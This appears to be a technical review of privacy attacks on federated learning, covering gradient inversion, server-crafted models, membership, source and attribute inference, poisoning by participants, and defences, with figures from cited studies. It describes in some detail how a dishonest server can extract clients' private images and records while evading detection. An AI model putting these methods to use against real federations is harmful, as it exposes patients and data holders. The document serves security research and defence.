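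Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the number of unknowns. Quadrupling the number of images doubles the limit, and increasing their resolution from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies it by seven. The proof assumes that the function the attacker minimizes has a single lowest point, which is rarely true for neural networks, but their experiments agree with the trend.

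Images are harder to rebuild when a batch repeats labels, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four small photos and measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10% of the full range, and a PSNR of 10 to an error of 32%. The PSNR was 22 when all four labels differed and 14 when they were all the same.

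Local steps cause a different problem. After the first step the client's model has changed, so the second gradient comes from a model the attacker has never seen. If the client takes U steps of size η, the server can compute

(w₀ − w_U) / η = g(w₀) + g(w₁) + … + g(w_U₋₁)

where w₀ is the model it sent out and w_U the one it got back. It knows neither the separate gradients nor the models in between. Du and colleagues measured the effect with a version of the attack by Geiping and colleagues. The client trained on the same few photos at every step. Their score is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to a neural network. It is 0 for identical images, and they treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

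| Local steps | 4 photos from CIFAR-10 | 8 photos from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

When the client instead used new photos at each step, the attack on CIFAR-10 failed once the client had taken about four steps, and knowing the batch size hardly helped. A client with thousands of records takes far more steps than that, though a phone with a few dozen records might not.

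Dividing a neuron's weight changes by its bias change still recovers the input after several local steps if only one record activates that neuron throughout. Each step of ordinary gradient descent adds some multiple of the input to the weight changes and the same multiple to the bias change, so their ratio stays the same. Either obstacle therefore hinders an attacker much less if they can make records activate separate neurons.

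### Crafted models

A dishonest server can arrange this. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) put an extra fully connected layer at the front of the model. Its neurons all measure the same property of an image, such as brightness, but each switches on at a different level.

The records (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.1) from the earlier example have average brightness 0.45 and 0.35. Neuron A activates above 0.3 and neuron B above 0.4, so both records activate A but only the first activates B. The server sets up the next layer so that a record contributes the same bias gradient to every neuron it activates, 0.5 for the first record and 0.3 for the second.

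| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.35, 0.475 (a blend) |
| Neuron B | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.7 (first record) |
| A minus B | 0.18, 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1 (second record) |

Subtracting one neuron's update from its neighbour's isolates the images that fall between their two thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, two images in a batch seldom fall into the same gap, and only images that share a gap come out blended. Guo and colleagues tested the method on batches of 64 photos and recovered exact copies of 60 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 61 on ImageNet.

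The layer is large, because every neuron needs a weight for every input value. For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 neurons need about 150 million weights. Later attacks are less conspicuous or reach further:

- Franziska Boenisch and colleagues add nothing to the model and instead rescale the existing weights so that few records activate each neuron. This returns images only if the model starts with a fully connected layer.
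- Yuxin Wen and colleagues lower the model's confidence in one class, so that an image of that class dominates the batch's gradient. The server then runs ordinary gradient matching on what is effectively a batch of one.
- LOKI, by Joshua Zhao and colleagues, sends each client different convolutional filters, which steer each client's gradients into different weights. The server can separate them even after secure aggregation.

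### Pruning, mixing and mild noise

Several low-overhead defences alter the data or the gradient with the aim of stopping the attack without preventing training. In gradient pruning, the client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero. Zhu and colleagues considered it the most effective defence that doesn't change the training set-up, and in their tests pruning 70% of the entries was enough to stop the attack.

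The client can also mix images before training. MixUp replaces each image with a weighted average of several, for example four, and mixes the labels in the same proportions. InstaHide does the same, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels so that the result looks like noise to a person. Four of the five researchers behind the 2021 evaluation had proposed InstaHide in 2020.

Huang and colleagues tested these defences with the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They assumed a strong attacker who knew, among other things, the labels and, for mixed images, the mixing proportions. The table gives the average LPIPS, where higher means better protection.

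| Defence | Model accuracy | LPIPS, batch of 1 | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Pruning 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Pruning 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| MixUp, 4 images | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| InstaHide, 4 images | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide and pruning 90% | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Images remained recognisable after 90% pruning, so the earlier advice to prune 70% was out of date within two years. MixUp alone also failed. Only InstaHide combined with pruning made the images in a batch of 32 almost unrecognisable, and it reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points.

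Huang and colleagues estimated how long it would take to undo InstaHide. With the best published method, recovering one image from a client with 5,000 images would take 934 hours on a single graphics card, compared with a quarter of an hour without the defence. If the client had 500,000 images, recovering one would take 493 years. An operator with 10,000 such cards could do that in under three weeks, and would have recovered the whole data set by then. A faster method would shorten the time.

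The LPIPS values here can't be compared with those of Du and colleagues, because LPIPS depends on which neural network compares the images. In a 2026 experiment, the same reconstructions scored 0.288 with one standard network and 0.087 with another. By Du and colleagues' criterion, even the undefended images here, at 0.19, would be unrecognisable. A threshold of 0.1 means little unless the network is named, and the pictures themselves are better evidence.

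### A network that learns to undo the defence

Pruning and noise disrupt gradient matching because the attacker is comparing a clean gradient with a damaged one. The damaged gradient can still contain information about the image, and in *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recover the image from it.

Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that has some images similar to the clients'. It computes each image's gradient on the current global model and applies the clients' defence to it. It then trains an ordinary three-layer network to predict the images from the altered gradients. Given a real client's gradient, the network reconstructs the client's images. Training took about an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the server repeats it if clients switch to another defence.

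Wu and colleagues trained the inversion network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos and attacked clients who held other photos from the same collection. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel when each client trained LeNet, a small network with 15,000 parameters, on one photo. The strongest earlier attack, from *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021), searches only among images that a generative model can produce.

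| Defence | Geiping and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sending only the sign of each entry | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| Pruning 99% | 0.138 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.124 | 0.012 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey picture would have an error of about 0.06 on these photos, so most of the earlier attacks did worse than a grey picture once the client used a defence. An error of 0.012 means a typical pixel is off by 0.11, which leaves the object recognisable.

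The attack depends on having suitable images. With 5,000 it worked almost as well as with 50,000, and with 500 it still beat the earlier attacks on defended gradients. The error was very high when the server had only photos of other classes, such as trucks and ships when the clients held cats and dogs. Adding artificial images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photos reduced the error to between 0.029 and 0.045 against the three defences. A server that runs a federation for chest scans could probably find public scans to use in the attack.

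Batch size is the bigger limitation. Wu and colleagues tested only batches of one and four, with clients sending single gradients. With four photos and the larger ResNet20, errors were between 0.035 and 0.039, not far below the error of a plain grey image. The result shows that pruning or mild noise doesn't remove the image from the gradient, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on a batch of 64. It also doesn't contradict differential privacy, because noise gives no useful guarantee without a strict limit on each record's influence.

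### The dispute over realistic conditions

The practical risk of these attacks affects decisions about real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded in 2023 that the hospitals' models might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Viktor Valadi and colleagues, describes the case. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software.

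Huang and colleagues were the first to test the attacks' assumptions systematically. Many image networks use batch normalisation (BatchNorm), which rescales the values inside each layer by the mean and variance of the current batch. The published code of Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker these statistics, although clients need not share them. When Huang and colleagues withheld them, reconstructions of 16 small photos lost detail, and a single ImageNet photo became unrecognisable. Withholding the labels also lowered the quality. Attackers can read labels from the gradient, but this method doesn't show how many images share a class, and in a batch of 16 photos from ten classes, some always do. Huang and colleagues advised clients to use BatchNorm but keep its statistics private, and to avoid batches smaller than 32.

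That advice has become harder to rely on. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) confirmed that earlier attacks were impractical when clients update their BatchNorm statistics during training, but built one that works in that case. Valadi and colleagues object that the new attack relies on the predictable structure of medical images, but that limitation gives hospitals little protection.

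Valadi and colleagues found that the server can recover the exact values of a batch's statistics even if the client shares only their running averages. By default, a client's new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's value. If the server sent out a mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. The calculation is exact if the client takes a single step.

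#### Du and colleagues: when the attacks fail

The study by Du and colleagues went further than that of Huang and colleagues, and concluded that gradient inversion is a limited threat with an honest server. Besides local steps, they varied these conditions:

- With ResNet-18 and one gradient per client, attacks worked on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than about 30, and struggled beyond that.
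- In nine networks trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, the risk was concentrated in the early rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about round 15.
- Fine details were lost. The attacker could recover the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and text and numbers vanished.
- Rounding each gradient entry to 2 bits, as some systems do to save bandwidth, stopped the attacks and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by no more than 5%. Clipping had almost no effect on them.

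The risk of image reconstruction is highest in early rounds, whereas Nasr and colleagues found that membership inference got easier as training went on. Stopping early therefore limits membership inference but does not protect the client against reconstruction in the early rounds.

The finding about rounding needs more caution. Du and colleagues tested rounding against three attacks. None of these used an inversion network like the one with which Wu and colleagues recovered images from gradients rounded to a single bit. Wu and colleagues used smaller networks and batches, so the two results don't contradict each other, but 2-bit rounding is not a privacy guarantee.

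The network's design also affects how well the attack works. Du and colleagues found that skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers, help the attacker considerably. Removing one near the front of ResNet-18 was enough to spoil the reconstruction. With GoogleNet, the attacker did better using the gradient of a single block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters, than using the full gradient. A client that sends only part of its update may therefore get no protection if that part is enough to reconstruct its images.

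#### Valadi and colleagues: large images and batches of one

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker favourable conditions, with batches of one, a single local step and known labels, and tested modern networks on ImageNet photos at 224 by 224 pixels. Of five networks, only Swin-T allowed a partial reconstruction, with coarse shapes and colours. With a second photo in the batch, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. Reconstruction also failed on three object-detection networks when the clients trained normally. For one of them, YOLOv8-nano, faint structure appeared when its BatchNorm used fixed statistics, which is not how people train it.

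An attack can fail because the image isn't recoverable or because the search went wrong. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues blended random noise into the true photo in small steps. At each step they checked whether moving towards the photo improved the gradient match more than any of ten random moves of the same length. For the object detectors, at least one random move did better in 88% to 97% of the comparisons, so the gradient match would not guide an attacker who starts from noise towards the photo. Two of the classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, passed this test when adapted to small photos, but the attack still failed, perhaps because many different images match their gradients about equally well.

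Small design choices sometimes determined whether a model leaked images. ResNet-18 leaked them if BatchNorm came before each convolution but not if it came after. SwinV2-T resisted reconstruction at full resolution, but a version adapted to 32 by 32 pixels leaked everything.

The conclusion that reconstruction is "improbable" in modern configurations rests on limited evidence. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting. They chose images that were easy to attack, which makes the failures more convincing, but they chose the ImageNet photo for its vulnerability on Swin-T, which may have made the other networks look safer. They state that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones that leaked. Their results also don't cover tables of patient data like those in the Swedish pilot.

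Clients increasingly start from a large pretrained model and train only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, so they send far fewer numbers. Guo and colleagues could still rebuild small photos, including faces, from those numbers, but not full-size ImageNet photos.

### Attacks with stronger image priors

Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who know more about typical images than that they are smooth. Such knowledge, called a prior, can make up for information that the gradient lacks. Jeon and colleagues used a generative model trained on data like the clients'. They also showed that a server without such data could learn the generative model from the gradients it receives during training.

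When a reconstruction method uses a strong prior, it is hard to tell what in the image came from the client. Guo and colleagues tested a method that searches the inputs of a pretrained image generator. It produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object even after they replaced the client's gradient with random numbers, as long as they supplied the label. A realistic picture of a dog from such a method is therefore evidence that the client had a photo of a dog, but not of what that dog looked like.

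Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, tried to keep the reconstruction consistent with the gradient. They used a flow-matching model, which learns how far and in which direction to move each pixel to turn noise into a realistic image. The model predicts only small moves for an image that already looks real, so the attacker adds the size of these moves to the gradient mismatch and minimises the total.

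They also extended the attack to clients that train for several local steps. The attacker looks for a point on the straight line between the model the client received and the one it returned, where the gradient of the dummy images points in the same direction as the whole update. This method, which Junyi Zhu and colleagues had introduced in 2023, means the attacker doesn't have to simulate the client's training.

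Each client trained on five batches before sending its update. After two passes over the data, the attack reached a PSNR of 20.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.3 for the 2023 method and 12.7 or less for three older ones. This challenges the claim that local steps are enough protection. Guo and colleagues never got a PSNR above 15.2 when they tested the method of Geiping and colleagues against local training on CIFAR-100, and Du and colleagues also used older matching methods. However, the networks and data differ, and five batches are still few.

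Light defences reduced the quality without preventing recognition. Baglin and colleagues report the structural similarity (SSIM) of the reconstructions, which is 1 for a perfect copy. It was 0.62 without a defence, 0.55 when clients pruned 5% of the update, 0.49 when they clipped it, and 0.47 when they added noise. More noise on the update had this effect:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Model accuracy | SSIM of the reconstruction |
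|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.3% | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 68.4% | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 59.8% | 0.47 |
| 0.002 | 10.0% | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.07 |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten classes, so the model became useless before the images disappeared. A better-tuned training method would probably tolerate more noise, because the model was only 70% accurate to begin with.

Baglin and colleagues stress that they trained their generator on ImageNet, not on the clients' data. That description is fair for the CIFAR-10 test, although both datasets contain everyday animals and vehicles. It is doubtful for their other test set, Tiny ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photos. On that set, the new attack barely improved on the 2023 method (a PSNR of 15.5 against 15.2). The researchers did not test the generator on very different images, such as X-rays.

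### What changes when the server is dishonest

The studies by Du and colleagues and by Valadi and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server throughout. Guo and colleagues also tested a dishonest server, which is little affected by most of the conditions that hinder an honest-but-curious one.

| Condition | Honest server matching gradients | Dishonest server, inserted layer | Dishonest server, altered parameters |
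|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Harder | Little effect | No effect |
| Higher resolution | Harder | No effect | Harder |
| Several local steps | Harder | No effect with an adapted layer | No effect |
| Well-trained model | Harder | No effect | Easier |
| Repeated labels | Harder | No effect | No effect |

The column for altered parameters describes the attack by Wen and colleagues. This attack becomes easier late in training, probably because a well-trained model separates the target's features more clearly. The advice to use larger batches and more local steps, and the finding that late rounds are safe, therefore apply only if clients can trust the server to send an unaltered model.

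Guo and colleagues and Du and colleagues regard crafted models as impractical because clients can detect them. Shi and colleagues, however, call dishonest participants a realistic threat that researchers have neglected. If the client's software fixes the network's architecture in advance, the server can't insert a layer, but it can still alter the parameters because clients receive new values for all of them every round.

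## 2021 to 2026: attacks that follow a client's model over many rounds

Large batches and many local steps make it hard for an honest-but-curious server to reconstruct a client's images, but they protect much less against membership inference, where the attacker already has a record and only needs to determine whether the client trained on it. The server can also gather evidence in every round the client joins. Nasr and colleagues trained attack networks for this, but since 2021 researchers have mostly used quantities that the server can compute with little computation for each snapshot of the client's model and then add up.

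When a client trains on a record, the loss on that record falls sooner in its model than in other clients' models, and its update points slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. In one round, either effect may be too small to distinguish from chance. But random variation changes sign from round to round, while the record's effect tends to keep the same sign, so an attacker can detect it by averaging over enough rounds. In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues found that the gap in average loss between members and non-members widened markedly after about 60 rounds, whether or not clients used a defence. They point out that defences against overfitting mostly aim to protect the final model, which leaves the models from earlier rounds exposed.

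*Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning* (Zari, Xu and Neglia, 2021) describes an early attack of this kind, which tracks the probability that a client's models give to a record's correct label. On CIFAR100 it was over four percentage points more accurate than existing attacks and used about a thousandth of the memory and a hundred-thousandth of the computation. The attacker still has to know some members of the training set in advance.

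### The client that fits a record best

Source inference names the client whose model has the lowest loss on a record as its owner. The Bayesian argument of Hu and colleagues for this rule assumes that training produces a model with a probability that shrinks exponentially as its total loss grows. The probability that client k holds record z is then the average, over the unknown remaining data, of

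σ( (ℓ₀(z) − ℓₖ(z)) / γ + log(λ / (1 − λ)) )

Here ℓₖ(z) is the loss on z under client k's model, and ℓ₀(z) is the typical loss under models trained without z. γ describes how random the training is, λ is the prior probability that z came from client k, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With ten clients, λ is 0.1. The formula then gives 10% if client k's loss equals the typical loss, and 45% if it is lower by 2 and γ is 1. Real training doesn't follow the assumed distribution exactly, but the attack needs only the ranking of the clients.

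The attack doesn't require the clients' parameters. In FedMD, a variant of federated learning, clients share only their models' predictions on a public data set. The server uses these predictions to train a copy of each client's model, then compares the copies' losses. On CIFAR-100 photos, the attack identified the correct client out of ten between 18% and 46% of the time, depending on the setting.

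Hu and colleagues also tried differential privacy. On shopping histories it lowered the attack's success rate from 34.8% to 24.8%, but the model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 32.1%, even though the ε of 6.8 covered only a single round. All their success rates come from the best round of training, which a real attacker couldn't identify.

### The angle between a record and an update

The cosine test, which Jiacheng Li, Ninghui Li and Bruno Ribeiro proposed in 2022, uses gradients instead of losses. The server computes the gradient of the candidate record on the global model it sent out, then measures the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the client's update, with the update's sign reversed because clients step against the gradient. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, this works because the gradients of different records in a large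 network behave like independent random vectors, which are nearly at right angles when they have many entries.

Suppose an update is the average of n record gradients, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. The cosine between the update and any one gradient is then 1/√n, which is 0.014 for 5,000 records. For a record outside the client's data, the cosine is usually within about 1/√d of zero, where d is the number of parameters, or 0.001 for a million parameters. So the test can work on clients with thousands of records, provided the model has many more parameters than the client has records.

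In practice, photos of cats have similar gradients, so the gradient of a new cat photo will also align with the update of a client that trained on many cats. This alignment occurs in every round, so averaging over rounds doesn't remove it. The server therefore needs an estimate of the cosine to expect from a client that doesn't hold the photo.

### FedMIA: the other clients as a comparison

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate this from the other clients' updates in *FedMIA*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They treat membership as a choice between two hypotheses:

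- H₀: the record is not in the target client's data.
- H₁: the record is in the target client's data.

The LiRA test of Carlini and colleagues compares how likely the evidence is under each. A server in federated learning has no model that it knows to contain the record, so it can't estimate H₁. It can estimate H₀, because if clients' data don't overlap, at most one other client holds the record. FedMIA therefore tests only whether the target's cosine is too high for a non-member. In round t, the score is

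Λₜ = Φ( (cₜ − μₜ) / sₜ )

where cₜ is the target's cosine, μₜ and sₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the other clients' cosines, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The attacker averages Λₜ over all rounds and accuses the client if the average exceeds a threshold.

For example, if the other clients' cosines have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a target cosine of 0.04 gives a score of 0.98. If the target's cosine is 0.03 in the next round, the score is 0.84, and the average is 0.91. A non-member's average should settle near 0.5. Averaging can also reveal a weak signal. If a member's cosine is typically half a standard deviation above the other clients' mean, no single round shows it clearly. But its average score would be about 0.64, which over 100 independent rounds is almost five standard deviations above 0.5. Real rounds aren't independent,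 so the gain from averaging is smaller.

Before computing μₜ and sₜ, FedMIA drops any client whose cosine is more than three standard deviations above the mean, because that client may hold the record. Most of the experiments use ten clients, and the filter never removes anyone in that case, since none of the nine non-target values can be more than √8 ≈ 2.83 standard deviations from their mean. The filter's failure seems harmless, because if another client holds the record, the target doesn't, and the outlier only makes the target's cosine look less unusual.

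The table gives the percentage of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker follows ten clients for 300 rounds. DermNet is a collection of skin-disease photos. In the diffusion-model tests, clients train an image generator and share only prompt embeddings, the numbers that control what the generator draws.

| Model and data | Loss, one snapshot | Cosine, one snapshot | Loss, many rounds | Cosine, many rounds | FedMIA with loss | FedMIA with cosine |
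|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR100 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 25.3 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 67.0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR100 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 16.8 | 44.0 | 57.4 | 68.7 |
| AlexNet, DermNet | 0.3 | 9.5 | 22.8 | 41.0 | 48.2 | 62.3 |
| ResNet18, DermNet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 32.2 | 19.9 | 35.6 | 31.8 |
| Diffusion model, CIFAR100 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Diffusion model, Tiny ImageNet | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

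Most of the improvement comes from using many rounds. For AlexNet on CIFAR100, using many rounds raised the cosine test from 7% to 55%, and comparing the client with other clients added another 12 points. That comparison mattered more for the loss test. No attack on the diffusion model found more than one in 20 members, though the clients in that case shared far less than a whole model.

These results also support Carlini and colleagues' objection to AUC. For AlexNet on the skin photos, the older loss attack had a higher AUC than FedMIA with the cosine (0.94 against 0.87), but it found only 23% of the members, while FedMIA found 62%.

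#### Six defences

Zhu, Li and colleagues tested each defence at several strengths and plotted the model's error against the share of members the attack found. Their score was the area between this curve and the edges of the unit square. A higher score means a better trade-off for the clients and a weaker attack.

| Defence | AlexNet, best older attack | AlexNet, FedMIA with cosine | ResNet18, best older attack | ResNet18, FedMIA with cosine |
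|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the updates | 0.304 | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.297 |
| Sending only part of each update | 0.329 | 0.309 | 0.355 | 0.300 |
| MixUp | 0.285 | 0.259 | 0.391 | 0.430 |
| Training on selected records | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Data augmentation | 0.325 | 0.318 | 0.571 | 0.569 |
| Augmentation and selected records | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.575 | 0.574 |

FedMIA was the strongest attack against noise and partial updates, but the one-snapshot cosine test was stronger against MixUp with ResNet18. Data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of each photo, protected ResNet18 best and left all the attacks about equally strong. Even the best combination of defences still leaked information when the model stayed accurate. The paper calls the loss-based version of FedMIA the winner under MixUp because its score is higher, but by the paper's own definition a higher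 score means a weaker attack, and this version was the weakest.

Secure aggregation blocks FedMIA by hiding individual updates from the server. Zhu, Li and colleagues consider its overhead too high for wide deployment. That objection is weak for ten hospitals, which can handle the roughly doubled traffic of the 2016 protocol.

### The model a client would have trained alone

Attribute inference can also exploit many rounds. In the gradient-based version, the attacker knows every field of a client's records except one and searches for the missing values whose gradients align best with the client's updates. This fails when the client has many records, because each update mixes them all. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) reports that on a regression task, where the model predicts a number such as an income, the attack does no better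 than guessing once the client has more than 256 records.

The alternative is to see which value a trained model fits best, and Diana and colleagues proved how well this works for linear regression with a yes-or-no field:

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E / θₛ²

The attacker subtracts what the known fields predict from the known outcome, divides by θₛ, the amount by which the hidden field changes the prediction, and rounds to 0 or 1. Rounding gives the wrong value only if the model's error on that record is at least θₛ/2, which makes its squared error at least θₛ²/4. If E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records, the attacker therefore gets at most a fraction 4E/θₛ² of them wrong.

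Suppose a model predicts medical bills, and smoking adds $20,000 to a bill. If the model's typical error is $4,000, the attacker can correctly tell whether a patient smokes in at least 84% of cases. If the error is $2,000, that rises to at least 96%. The attack therefore works best on a model that closely fits the client's records. The global model has to fit every client's data, so the attacker would rather have the model the client would have trained alone.

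Driouich, Neglia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* that the server can work out the model that best fits a client's own data without ever receiving it. Suppose a linear model has one parameter, and the client raises it by 0.30 when it receives 1.0 and by 0.10 when it receives 2.0. The increase shrinks by 0.20 for each unit, so it would reach zero at 2.5, which is the client's best value. If the client uses all its data at every step, d + 1 such exchanges are enough to recover a linear model with d parameters exactly. If batches are random, the result is approximate and improves with more exchanges.

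The exact method requires some clients to communicate a number of times proportional to d, which makes it impractical for large networks. For these, Driouich and colleagues train a second network to predict a client's update from the model the client received, then search for a model on which the predicted update is zero. In their experiments, ten clients took part and the attacker saw 100 of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the share of hidden fields inferred correctly. The flight-price model is the only regression, and its hidden field was the type of journey.

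| Data | Gradient matching | Global model | Client's last model | Reconstructed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight prices | 73.1% | 70.7% | 70.2% | 77.8% |
| Census records (Adult) | 67.6% | 61.3% | 62.1% | 73.1% |
| Synthetic data | 66.3% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |

The reconstructed model outperformed the global model by 7 to 12 points. It also improved source inference on the three tabular data sets, but only by about two points over Hu and colleagues' attack.

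In 2024, Diana and colleagues compared a server that only watches with one that interferes. For neural networks, the server that watches uses the last model the client returned. The server that interferes sends the target a model based on the target's own earlier results, as the isolating server of Nasr and colleagues does. It also changes that model slightly each time, imitating the optimiser Adam, so a client would not detect the attack by checking whether its own model had come back unchanged.

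| Attack | Income, Louisiana (10 clients) | Income, whole US (51 clients) | Medical bills (2 clients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, watching | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Last returned model, watching | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Interfering for 10 rounds | 82.0% | 63.5% | 95.9% |
| Interfering for 50 rounds | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| Client's true own model | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

The hidden field was gender in the income data and smoking in the medical data. After 50 rounds of interference, the attack did as well as it would have with the client's own true model.

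These accuracies overstate how much the attacker learns about individuals. Smokers have higher medical bills everywhere, so a model trained on other people would also reveal who smokes. Diana and colleagues divided the Louisiana records in a way that made gender and income more strongly related within some clients than overall. An attacker who exploits that relation learns about the client's data set as a whole, which is closer to property inference.

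The two papers also differ on classification. Driouich and colleagues' attack on the reconstructed model beat gradient matching on both classification tasks, but preliminary tests by Diana and colleagues suggest that gradient matching works better for classification. Diana and colleagues argue that attacking a linear classifier gives the same answer for everyone with the same label, for example "male" for every high earner.

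### Participants who poison the training

Participants can also attack over many rounds by changing the global model and checking whether other clients' training reverses the change. Gradient ascent and the wrong-label attack by Mo and colleagues both work this way. In the wrong-label attack, if the model still classifies a record correctly after the attacker mislabels it, an honest client probably holds that record.

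The attackers hide the manipulation with correctly labelled records, which they choose one at a time to turn their update as far from the honest ones as they can without making it an outlier. The next table gives accuracies from the best round, where guessing would score 50%. The clients' data had the same distribution, and the attackers knew the honest clients' updates, which real participants wouldn't know.

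| Data | Watching only | Gradient ascent | Mo and colleagues | Mo and colleagues, against their own defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 64% | 83% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 73% | 91% | 71% |
| STL10 (photos) | 62% | 81% | 90% | 83% |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 63% | 82% | 93% | 79% |

The attack on the hospital records lost at most eight points when the attacker did not know the honest updates. It neared 100% when three of ten clients were malicious, which limits how far the result applies to a federation of known hospitals.

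In the defence, the server computes each update's average angle to all the others and discards the updates with the largest averages. The attack still did much better than guessing. The defence also conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that the server needs to compare.

### Recognising who sent an update

A server that receives updates without client names must work out which ones came from the same client before it can follow that client over many rounds. *IntraShuffler* does this by matching similar updates. *Fingerprint Attack* (2023) had already used this method on language models, where it linked shuffled gradients from the same client far more often than chance, and perfectly in some settings.

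*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (Akarma, Syed and colleagues, 2026) shows how a server can identify which client sent an anonymous update. The experiment used motion-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, divided among ten clients, as a stand-in for sensor data from vehicles. The server knows the senders for the first eight rounds, trains classifiers on those updates, and then identifies the senders in rounds 9 to 20. Three different classifiers were right nearly every time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attack requires the server to know the senders at first, for instance because the operator added anonymity later.

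The paper's defence results are harder to believe. Clipping each update to length 1, without any noise, reportedly cut the attack's accuracy to 12.7% while the model stayed 94.4% accurate. But clipping changes only an update's length, and the attack's classifiers already rescale every update to the same length. Clipping could still have reduced the attack's accuracy indirectly by changing the course of training, but the paper doesn't show this.

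The stated privacy guarantees are also wrong. For a noise multiplier of 0.1, the paper reports ε ≈ 296 over 20 rounds, but its own formula gives about 1,200. Both values are too large to provide meaningful privacy, as Akarma and colleagues acknowledge for low noise.

### Uneven data, longer local training and more clients

Hu and colleagues varied how much clients' data differed and how many passes each client made over its data per round. The table shows how often source inference identified the correct client out of ten.

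| Data | Clients' data | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearly alike | 16.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 56.8% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| Handwritten digits | Nearly alike | 12.1% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Handwritten digits | Very different | 58.4% | 53.1% | 42.3% |
| Shopping histories | Nearly alike | 15.6% | 21.9% | 28.2% |
| Shopping histories | Very different | 67.1% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

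Non-IID data help the server, partly because if only one client has photos of deer, its model will have the lowest loss on any deer photo, including ones it never saw. Zhu, Li and colleagues also found more members as data became more uneven, and they note that when a client has a single class, the label alone is a strong guide to membership. The 51% on CIFAR-10 with nearly identically distributed data is therefore better evidence that models memorise individual records than the headline 67%. Uneven data hindered the poisoning attack on the object photos (91% fell to 79% on CIFAR-10) but not on the hospital records.

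Longer local training usually lets a client's model fit its own records more closely. FedMIA identified more members as local training increased from one pass to nine, although the plain averaged cosine test hardly improved. On the digits, source inference became less accurate with more passes when clients' data were very different, perhaps because the model also got better at other clients' digits. More local steps also make images harder to rebuild, but a hospital that lengthens local training for that reason may make its patients' membership easier to infer.

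Adding clients weakens attacks by other participants, including the poisoning attack, but not attacks by the server. FedMIA got stronger as the number of clients rose from 2 to 20, probably because more clients give a better estimate of what a non-member looks like. Driouich and colleagues saw little change as the number rose from 10 to 100.

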